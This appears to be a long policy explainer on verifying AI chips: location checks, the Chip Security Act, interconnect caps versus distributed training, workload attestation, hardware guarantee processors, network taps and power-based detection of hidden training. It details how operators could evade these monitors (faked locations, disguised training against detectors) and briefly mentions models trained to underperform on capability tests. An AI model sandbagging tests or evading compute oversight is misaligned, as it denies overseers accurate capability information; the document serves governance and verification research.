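Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal travels that distance and back in only a third of a millisecond, so small delays in network equipment can affect the estimate. This accuracy is usually enough to identify a country, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. The method also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia without affecting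 the result. A well-resourced attacker might also fake the location, for instance by extracting the chip's private key and using it to answer from a permitted country.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It estimates location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, but it gave no start date. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one leading company might use for a single training run. The signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H100, according to Voltgrid News.

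### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It wouldn't require chips to stop working if they turned up in the wrong place.

A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that could reveal illegal diversion. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the options include "periodic" audits, which needn't be unannounced. An owner with enough warning could move the evidence before the auditors arrived. Rehman, who has no legal background, also considers the one-year deadline far too long.

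The industry has made conflicting statements about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the mandates were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

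Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which is stronger evidence that tracking is practical on its newer chips. The association's objection is still partly valid for older chips and for owners who try to fake a location, but it doesn't apply to on-site audits, which need no new technology.

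As of 5 December 2026, the act isn't law, but congressional leaders have agreed to attach it and two other bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. China condemned the plan in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed.

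Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching the act to one greatly improves its chances. But negotiators hadn't released the final text by 4 December and could still change the wording. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), published just before Scott chaired a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, the head of an advocacy group estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. If the act becomes law this month and keeps the House committee's deadline, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

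## Caps on cluster size and on the links between chips

A cluster cap limits how many AI chips can work together. It addresses a gap in licence totals, which don't show whether 100,000 chips worked on one job or on 100,000 separate ones. Chips in an approved group exchange data at full speed, but data leaving the group must use a slow link. Each chip keeps its full computing power, so the owner can still run many small jobs. No chip on the market has such a cap built in, but researchers have tested a software version on four chips.

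### Why large training runs need fast links

In a large training run, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different examples. In ordinary training, the groups combine their adjustments after every step to keep the copies identical. Inference doesn't require this, because each copy can answer a user's question without exchanging data with the others.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic needed to train and to run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. In training, each group of chips has to send and receive a full set of weight adjustments at every step. At two bytes per weight, each set is about 1.34 terabytes, so if a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic averages almost 270 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. A group of 72 chips answering questions with the same model needs about 1.4 megabytes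 per second, because it takes in and sends out only text.

Home internet connections are far too slow for ordinary training, in which copies of the model combine their adjustments at every step. The research group Epoch AI calculates that training a model of this size that way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

### Fixed Set and the limit of 1 GB per second

RAND researchers described Offline Licensing and also proposed a cluster cap that they called Fixed Set. The manufacturer would tightly connect a small number of chips and make it hard to network them with others.

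In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on a similar idea. BIS (2023) described a set of AI chips, for example up to 256, whose data transfer to or from anything outside the set would be capped at 1 GB per second in at least one direction. Each chip might prove that it belonged to the set by signing messages to the others with a key held in a tamper-proof part of the chip. Products with this cap could be exempt from export controls. BIS also asked what they would cost, how long they would take to bring to market and whether there would be any demand for them.

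Limiting data flow in one direction would be enough to slow ordinary training, because each group of chips has to send its own adjustments and receive the other groups'. A limit on outgoing data alone would still let the owner load a new model quickly.

The United States had already tried a much looser limit on links. Its October 2022 export rule covered powerful chips only if their links could carry at least 600 GB per second, so Nvidia made versions for China that carried 400. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the October 2023 rule stopped using link speed to decide which chips to control.

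Policy proposals still include these caps. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of US proposals from 2025, lists fixed sets of chips and slower links as possible conditions for exporting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five included restrictions on link speed or signal delay. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside link that is fast enough for text but not for training. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology if inspectors had access to the site.

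### Legal limits on cluster size

A government can also limit cluster size by law, without changing the chips. Owners could still connect too many chips, so the law would depend on registration, penalties and inspectors who could find undeclared clusters. However, it could cover chips already in use, whereas a built-in cap would mostly apply to new ones.

Proposed thresholds vary widely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that regulatory proposals often cite 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, the figure in the revoked US order. Ansari points out that the order applied only to clusters with networking above 100 gigabits per second. An owner who used slower links wouldn't have had to report the cluster. The draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100s, a threshold more than 6,000 times lower than the order's. It would also ban training runs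 above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Both thresholds measure only computing speed. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that some chips have far more memory relative to their speed than an H100 does. A cluster of these could stay under the treaty's threshold yet hold a model about three times as large as 16 H100s could. Rahman would therefore make owners register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a memory limit might be enough. If it isn't, governments could lower the size threshold further, but they would then have to track more chips and intrude on more owners.

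### What a capped cluster can compute in a year

Suppose again that each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so one chip does about 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in that time. Sixteen chips do about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and 1,000 chips do about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

For comparison, Rahman cites Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train GPT-5, released in 2025. The largest training runs since then have probably used more.

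| Chips | FLOP in a year | Time to reach the treaty's ban at 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to match GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 years | 330 years |
| 128 | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 months | 41 years |
| 256 | 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 months | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4 weeks | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 7 hours | 19 days |

A cluster of 16 chips is too small to train a frontier model on its own. A cluster of 1,000 chips could match GPT-4 after 20 months of training, but few developers would wait that long. According to a model that Rahman uses, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worthwhile at current rates of progress, because someone who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. If a treaty slowed progress, the longest worthwhile run might rise to about two years.

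The sets of 128 and 256 chips are a harder problem because, even with no outside connection, 256 chips could do about as much computation in a year as DeepSeek used to train V3. Much smaller sets would prevent this, but would struggle to run large models. Sixteen H100s, for example, have 1,280 GB of memory, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1's weights take up at two bytes each. A cap large enough to run the largest models therefore also allows a good deal of training.

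Any limit that counts chips also becomes looser as chips get faster. The draft treaty avoids this by measuring capacity in H100s.

### Exchanging updates less often

Capping the links is meant to stop an owner from combining many sets of chips into one large cluster. Suppose several sets are training a model with a trillion weights and exchange 2 TB of updates after each step. Over a link of 1 GB per second, each exchange takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the chips then wait for the exchange, they compute only about 0.5% of the time, and the run takes about 200 times as long as it would over very fast links.

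The sets could instead exchange updates once every 500 steps. They would compute for 5,000 seconds and then spend 2,000 seconds on the exchange, so the run would take only 1.4 times as long. If they could keep computing during the exchange, there would be almost no delay.

This is called low-communication training. Its best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It repeats the following cycle:

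1. Each site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy for many steps, using different data.
2. It calculates how far each weight has moved since the last exchange.
3. The sites average these movements and use the result to update the shared weights.
4. Every site starts again from the updated weights.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, and too much drift makes the final model worse. Later versions send the weights in pieces while training continues. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which a central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, so a slow or broken site doesn't hold up the others. With two data centres and one-second steps, a model with 5 billion weights needs about 0.5–3.8 gigabits per second between sites, compared with 85–391 for ordinary training.

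### Distributed training results up to late 2026

In older papers, the largest model trained across distant sites has 10 billion weights. The record is now about ten times that, although the largest models aren't the best evidence that training across distant sites works.

| Run | Weights | Sites and chips | Links | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX, June 2025 | 107 billion | Decentralized clusters | Low bandwidth | 357 times the throughput of ordinary syncing |
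| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | About 20 participants with 8 chips each | Ordinary internet | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, April 2026 | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | Same quality as training in one data centre |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 48 single chips in 5 US data centres | Ordinary internet | About 65% of data-centre speed |

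The DiLoCoX experiment used the model with the most weights. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported on the experiment, and the company 0G gives the throughput figure. But DiLoCoX is a training framework, and 0G hasn't released a finished model trained with it, whereas Covenant's developers have released their model.

*Orion-100B*, the developer's report by Cruz, describes the model's training run as the largest over the open internet. It was only an early run, on 48 Nvidia A100s according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. At the reported 30% of peak speed, these chips together do about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). These chips would therefore need more than four and a half years to train Orion-100B on the 1.1 trillion tokens that Covenant-72B's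 developers used.

Covenant-72B is stronger evidence, because its developers finished training it. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes it as broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in single data centres, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to a good model from 2023 or 2024. Each participant's eight Nvidia B200 chips had about as much capacity as 18 H100s, so groups barely above the draft treaty's threshold trained a useful model together. However, the run took only 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and GPT-5 took almost 140 times as much.

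The smaller Google run shows that the links can be slow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the run used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training, with no loss of quality on standard tests.

Companies will keep improving decentralized training even if nobody wants to evade a cap, because a single site can't always get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* found that a training run across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre would be technically feasible.

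### What a cap still does if distributed training works

A cap of 1 GB (8 gigabits) per second no longer prevents large-scale training by itself. Google's researchers used slower links between their four regions. Rahman writes that Fixed Set would directly block the communication DiLoCo needs, but it would do so only if the cap were far lower than the one BIS suggested.

Even so, distributed training costs more than training at a single site. In Rahman's simulation of clusters no larger than 16 H100s, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about three times as much over links of 100 megabits per second. Most of the lost efficiency comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data. Exchanging updates infrequently wastes another 2–10% of the computation, and compressing them wastes about 1%.

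Slowing the links from 100 to 10 megabits per second makes the simulated hardware for the same run cost about 90 times as much, or almost $2.8 billion. These figures are uncertain, because Rahman derived the formulas from experiments with at most 16 copies and applied them to as many as 250 times that number. The general conclusion is more secure. Rahman finds that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold with clusters below every proposed registration threshold, though at a much higher cost than ordinary training.

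Tripling the cost would put a company well behind its commercial rivals. A government that wanted a forbidden model badly enough might pay, but it would also need staff at many more sites, any of whom could report the project. Ansari calls the usefulness of networking limits "increasingly questionable". That is fair if the limits have to prevent large training runs by themselves, but they can still make such runs slower, more expensive and harder to keep secret.

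The slow link would have to be part of the hardware or under an inspector's control. Rahman rejects the alternative of slowing internet connections in general, because there are too many customers to check and the public wouldn't accept it.

### A much lower cap and its effect on inference

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a cap about one-thousandth of the BIS figure. Their cluster had two computers, each with two A100s. Ordinary training sent 2–3 GB per second between the computers, while text inference averaged about 10 KB, so they propose a limit of 1 MB per second.

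They also trained a model with 8 billion weights using DiLoCo, with one exchange every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still caused bursts of 150–200 MB per second, which set off the alarm. Under a hard limit of 1 MB per second, the trillion-weight model's 2 TB exchange would take 23 days.

The margin is smaller if the developer compresses the updates. Covenant-72B's developers made theirs 146 times smaller with negligible loss of quality. At that ratio, the 2 TB would shrink to about 14 GB, which takes just under four hours to send at 1 MB per second. If the chips exchanged updates every 500 steps and kept computing during each exchange, the run would take about 2.7 times as long as on fast links. This estimate includes only the delay, and nobody has published a run of that size showing that the model would still be good.

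Lowering the cap further would interfere with inference. In the test, generating one image every two seconds already produced peaks of 700 KB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB per second for 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, which is above their proposed limit, so a busy commercial site would need a higher limit. Loading the model through a 1 MB-per-second link would take more than two weeks. They suggest exceptions for rare bursts, or a trusted server that checks a model before sending it to the chips.

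Some limits are clearly compatible with commercial inference, since Anthropic already restricts outgoing data to make its models' weights harder to steal. But a cap on links may not stop further training after the main run, because reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, consists mostly of inference. Developers can also choose to adjust only a small share of the weights.

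Another limitation of the test is that the monitoring software ran on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner could easily have falsified the readings. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the company Amodo has built a prototype that limits each tray of chips with a separate network processor.

### Why a low cap harms scientific computing

Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test weather simulation or other scientific work. Some of this work would be unaffected because the job fits inside one set or consists of many independent calculations. But a large weather simulation divides the atmosphere into blocks, and each group of chips has to send data about the edge of its block to the groups handling neighbouring blocks.

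Suppose a block is 1,000 cells long, 1,000 wide and 100 high, and the simulation tracks five quantities at four bytes each. The sides contain about 400,000 cells, so the group has to send 8 MB at every step. If computing each step takes a tenth of a second, a link of 1 GB per second adds only 8% to that time. At 1 MB per second, sending the data takes eight seconds, and the simulation runs about 80 times slower than it would with no data to send. The groups can't wait 500 steps to exchange data, because a storm might cross the boundary in the meantime.

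In these examples, 1 GB per second is fast enough for both weather simulation and low-communication training. At 1 MB per second, the simulation takes about 80 times as long, and the compressed training run takes 2.7 times as long. Lowering the cap can therefore slow scientific simulation more than AI training.

Nobody has published a bandwidth limit that stops distributed training and spares scientific computing. The amount of data that training needs to send between chips also keeps falling, so a limit that worked this year might not work next year. A regulator could exempt research centres from the cap, but would then need a way to check that they weren't using their chips to train AI models.

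## Checking what a chip is computing

Workload attestation applies attestation to the job a chip is running and could show a regulator, for example, whether an exempted research centre was training AI models. Chips on the market can already attest to their firmware, but no product can prove what a large cluster has been doing. Researchers are therefore also testing methods that don't rely on data reported by the chip itself, such as meters on power cables and taps on network cables.

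### Three claims about a workload

The easiest claim to check is that a chip ran a particular program. The chip computes and signs a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The verifier compares this hash with the hash of the approved program.

Proving how much computation the chip did is harder, because it also requires a meter that the owner can't alter. Usage reports depend on such a meter.

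The hardest thing to prove is that the chip did nothing else. An operator can support the other two claims with evidence about one job, but that evidence can't rule out a second job. The records would have to cover every chip for the whole period, including the hours when the operator says the chips were idle. Even a small gap matters in a large data centre. If 2% of the time on 100,000 chips is unaccounted for, that is equivalent to 2,000 chips. In a year, those could do about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

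A rule that requires developers to report their computation can work with only the first two claims, as long as developers are honest about which jobs they ran. A ban on large training runs needs the claim that nothing else ran, because a developer who broke the ban wouldn't declare the run.

### What today's chips can attest

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that hides code and data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. Nvidia's H100 has one. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into each chip during manufacture, and the chip produces a signed report on its firmware, which a protected area of the server's main processor then verifies. A cloud customer can check the report before sending a confidential model to someone else's data centre.

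In April 2026, Ansari wrote that this protection didn't yet cover jobs running on several AI chips at once. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, does cover them. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts all the connections between these chips and processors, which no earlier platform did for a whole rack. Nvidia says the platform's chips are in full production, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* says the rack runs almost as fast with encryption as without it.

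This is a large advance, but a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips would fill almost 1,400 racks. To check a training run across all of them, a verifier would have to combine the racks' reports, confirm which racks had worked together and make sure no report was missing.

A signed report about firmware also doesn't show whether the chip is training a model. In principle, an attested program could report much more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove it had avoided a certain dataset or run a certain safety test without revealing the model. But Ansari cites Heim and colleagues, who found that such detailed checks weren't yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data.

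These environments also have a different commercial purpose, which is to protect a customer from the machine's owner, whereas a regulator may suspect the owner, who has physical access to the chip for years. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older environment of this kind. Since customers choose which jobs to protect, a valid report about one job gives no information about the others. The encryption can also hide an undeclared job from an inspector.

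### Training records that a verifier partly reruns

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep a record of each training run for inspectors to check afterwards. In Ansari's summary, the scheme works roughly as follows:

1. During training, firmware on the chip regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes its hash.
2. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
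3. Inspectors choose a sample of chips and compare their logs with the developer's account of the run.
4. They rerun parts of the training to check that one snapshot really leads to the next.

Inspectors can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that a sample of *k* records includes at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsified 0.1% of the records, however many records there were.

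Each check can still take a lot of computation. Rerunning one hour of training on 100,000 chips takes 100,000 chip-hours, so inspectors with 1,000 similar chips would need just over four days. They would therefore want to check much smaller pieces of the run.

They also need somewhere to do it, since developers won't hand over their weights. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the weights secret, but Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for large training runs and suggested a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues point to a 2026 design by Tlaie Boria, in which the developer reruns the disputed computation in an attested facility that controls what data leaves.

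Even an honest rerun may not give exactly the same result, because AI chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which a dishonest operator could exploit. Cryptographic methods have had problems too. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, cite a finding that operators can cheat some zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little effort.

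Even a perfect record of a training run would not show what else the chips did. To rule out a second job, the verifier needs to account for each chip's whole capacity.

### The guarantee processor

The FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) design would keep such a record next to the chip. Petrie and colleagues would seal the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor in one enclosure. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read some of the chip's internal state. One guarantee processor could serve several AI chips in the same enclosure.

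Suppose 1,000 chips report a total of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the operator's declared jobs account for 9.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The other 5% is unexplained, however well the operator has documented the declared jobs. The guarantee processors would also prevent the operator from counting the same computation toward two jobs.

Guarantee processors could exchange signed and encrypted messages to combine their counts across a cluster. The verifier might learn only that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, not the exact amount. If the design worked as intended, it could support all three claims about a workload, at least for chips that had these processors.

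It could also enforce rules. Besides the licences, location checks and cluster caps that other designs offer, Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could:

- stop a training run at a set amount of computation;
- require capability tests during training, and refuse to continue if the model scored too high;
- block risky types of model above a low limit on computation;
- encrypt a finished model so that only approved devices could run it.

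Limits on computation are the easiest of these rules to enforce, because the processor only has to count operations. Rules based on capability tests are much harder to enforce. A developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Checking for such training would also mean looking closely at the developer's methods, making it difficult to keep them private.

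The guarantee processor would also have to be fast, because the links on an AI chip can carry hundreds of gigabytes per second. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the chip. FlexHEG is still a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have weaker security and support only simpler rules.

### Taps on the data centre's network cables

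Governments would have to trust the guarantee processor, yet each might suspect that another had tampered with it during manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that concluded no single technique could rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary. They propose a network device that doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

The device would sit on every data cable between the data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of each piece of data that passed through and send it to the verifier, while the operator kept the original data. The verifier could later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would rerun the job and check that the declared input produced the recorded output.

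Each side can check the other with a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two. The operator gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier and can confirm that it contains only hashes. The device also standardizes the traffic's timing and format to remove places where either side could hide a message.

The taps wouldn't prevent hidden training, but they would make it hard to get the results out. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 TB. An operator who sent it through the cables would leave hashes for all 2 TB and might later have to explain them. Inspectors would still have to watch the building to stop someone from carrying the model out on a storage device or sending it over an undeclared link.

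A hidden model could also stay inside the cluster and answer questions. Its answers would go through the taps, so the operator would have to present them as a declared model's output, and rerunning that model could expose the difference. Cankaya and colleagues are also working on taps for the connections within a cluster, which would record more of the computation directly.

Storing the data could be a burden, because a link running constantly at 100 gigabits per second carries about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day, and the operator would have to keep it for as long as the agreement required. The device exists only as a design, but its parts are ordinary. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

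### How much work a power meter can miss

A meter on the power cable is simpler than any of these devices, and the operator's software can't change its readings. Every operation uses energy, so extra work should show up in the total. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation an operator could hide even from a perfect meter. The total energy has three parts:

total energy = energy of declared work + energy of hidden work + overhead

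The verifier knows the total energy used and, in this analysis, how many operations the operator declared. But the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of the number format. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules depending on the data.

Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the A100's 16-bit capacity, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. That work could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts, a range of 143 watts, and the overhead is uncertain by another 41 watts. If hidden operations use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, the combined 184 watts could power 3.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> of them per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The hidden work can exceed that capacity because the chip runs faster in some other formats.

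This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without raising the total energy above what honest work could have used. A power meter alone therefore can't show that nothing else ran.

If the verifier reruns the declared work, measures its energy and knows the chip's clock speed, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.34. Without the clock speed, the worst case is still about 1, and nobody yet has a deployable way to read the clock from outside.

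The figure falls to 0.059 if we also assume that each hidden operation uses at least 2.53 picojoules, as in the AI workloads that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and that the chip has the overhead of a busy chip. If 0.059 applied across a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it would still equal the peak output of 5,900 chips, which could do about 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, almost three times the compute used to train GPT-5. The bound for a whole data centre might be higher or lower, since the operator could spread the work across chips in many ways.

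### Recognizing training by its pattern

A verifier can learn more from power readings by tracking how they change over time. Training and inference draw power in different patterns because only training keeps updating the model's weights.

Three studies tested whether software could tell different kinds of computing apart on real chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also measured an H200's current, but trained a detector only on permitted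 work.

In a fourth study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) covered a whole data centre, but only in simulation. They looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging data.

| Study | Evidence | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy across the whole collection, which includes disguised runs | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
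| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds each, on one H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged; all 188 hidden episodes caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues, data-centre study | Simulated power readings | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected | 87% of runs caught within a day for the most effective disguise |

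Rahman and Tajdari's method is the cheapest because the chips already take the readings. But the readings reach the verifier through software that the operator may control, so the method needs hardware that prevents tampering. It is clearly useful in the cloud, where the company that owns the chips can monitor a customer who can't change the readings.

Their test was also the toughest. They developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the detector after each one. The detector's lowest score, 43%, was against an evader who had studied it. When the disguise was new to the detector, its accuracy was below 90% for five of the 20 families.

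Gargiulo and Kulp's probe belongs to the verifier, so the operator would have to change the job itself to fool it. In their tests, doing this reduced training speed by 28–69%. They also added a rule that raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%, but this result is weaker evidence than the others because they designed the rule for that disguise.

A detector with 98% accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. In a data centre running 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, it would catch about 99 of those runs and wrongly flag about 303 other jobs, so about three in four alarms would be false.

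Accuracy can also drop when the workload changes. Kimpson took two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on new recordings from the same type of chip. One detected the hidden training but also misclassified all the declared reading of users' prompts as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

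With Kimpson's detector, the operator declares every kind of work the chip will do, and the verifier records the current during each kind. The detector then flags anything that doesn't resemble these recordings, so it needs no examples of training. Scher and Thiergart suggested this approach earlier, but Kimpson found no previous test of it with sensors outside the chip.

The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. An alarm started when the detector flagged three of five consecutive windows. Over a test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training, 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, among declared inference. The detector caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored. The median delay was 3 seconds for those that set off a new alarm, but 47 episodes began when an alarm was already on.

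The 188 episodes all used the same kind of disguise. Kimpson tested four other kinds in separate recordings, and the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each. But none of the disguises adapted to the detector, and Kimpson didn't test the kind that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies. The model was also tiny, with 168 million weights.

The bigger weakness is the reference, the inspectors' record of declared work. If they forget to record one kind of work, the alarm usually stays on whenever the chip does that work. When idle time was missing from the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle period. This makes the detector useless, but inspectors can tell that something is wrong.

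A corrupted reference is more dangerous. When the reference recordings included training, the detector learned to accept training as normal and could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included a kind of work missing from the recordings used to teach the detector what was normal. The detector then raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes.

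Inspectors would therefore have to watch the reference recordings being made and regularly test the detector with known training runs. Such a test exposed the silent detector, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But one of the corrupted detectors still recognized ordinary training while missing a disguised run, so the test jobs have to resemble declared work as closely as a hidden job might.

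References also go out of date. With a reference from a few minutes of one session, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The detector also flags anything undeclared, so its alarm was on for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI. An operator would have to declare every scientific simulation and software test, or inspectors would spend their time investigating harmless jobs.

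### From one chip to a cluster

Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time and did declared inference for less than half an hour. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour.

To keep false alarms to ten a day across 100,000 chips, each chip could raise only one every 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 chip-days without a false alarm, for example 1,000 chips for a month. Inspectors could relax the requirement by responding only when many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run needs many chips. But one software update could change the readings of thousands of chips at once, so inspectors couldn't assume that false alarms were independent.

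A meter for the whole building makes it unnecessary to monitor each chip separately. In the simulated data centre, two readings a second were enough. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. In a small experiment on a real chip, training with this disguise also took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

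These results depend on the simulation. Its model of training power comes from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with real readings. Some legitimate jobs, such as processing a large batch of documents, also have a regular rhythm. If the data centre had permission for small training runs, the meter would detect those too, but its readings wouldn't show which rhythm came from which run or how large each run was.

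A convincing test would need a real cluster with many chips, an external meter and several large models serving users whose demand rose and fell. It would have to run for weeks, include permitted training, and measure how much hidden computation the detector could miss as well as how often it raised an alarm. An independent team that knew how the detector worked would then try to evade it. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several chips with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware.

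## How each design could be abused

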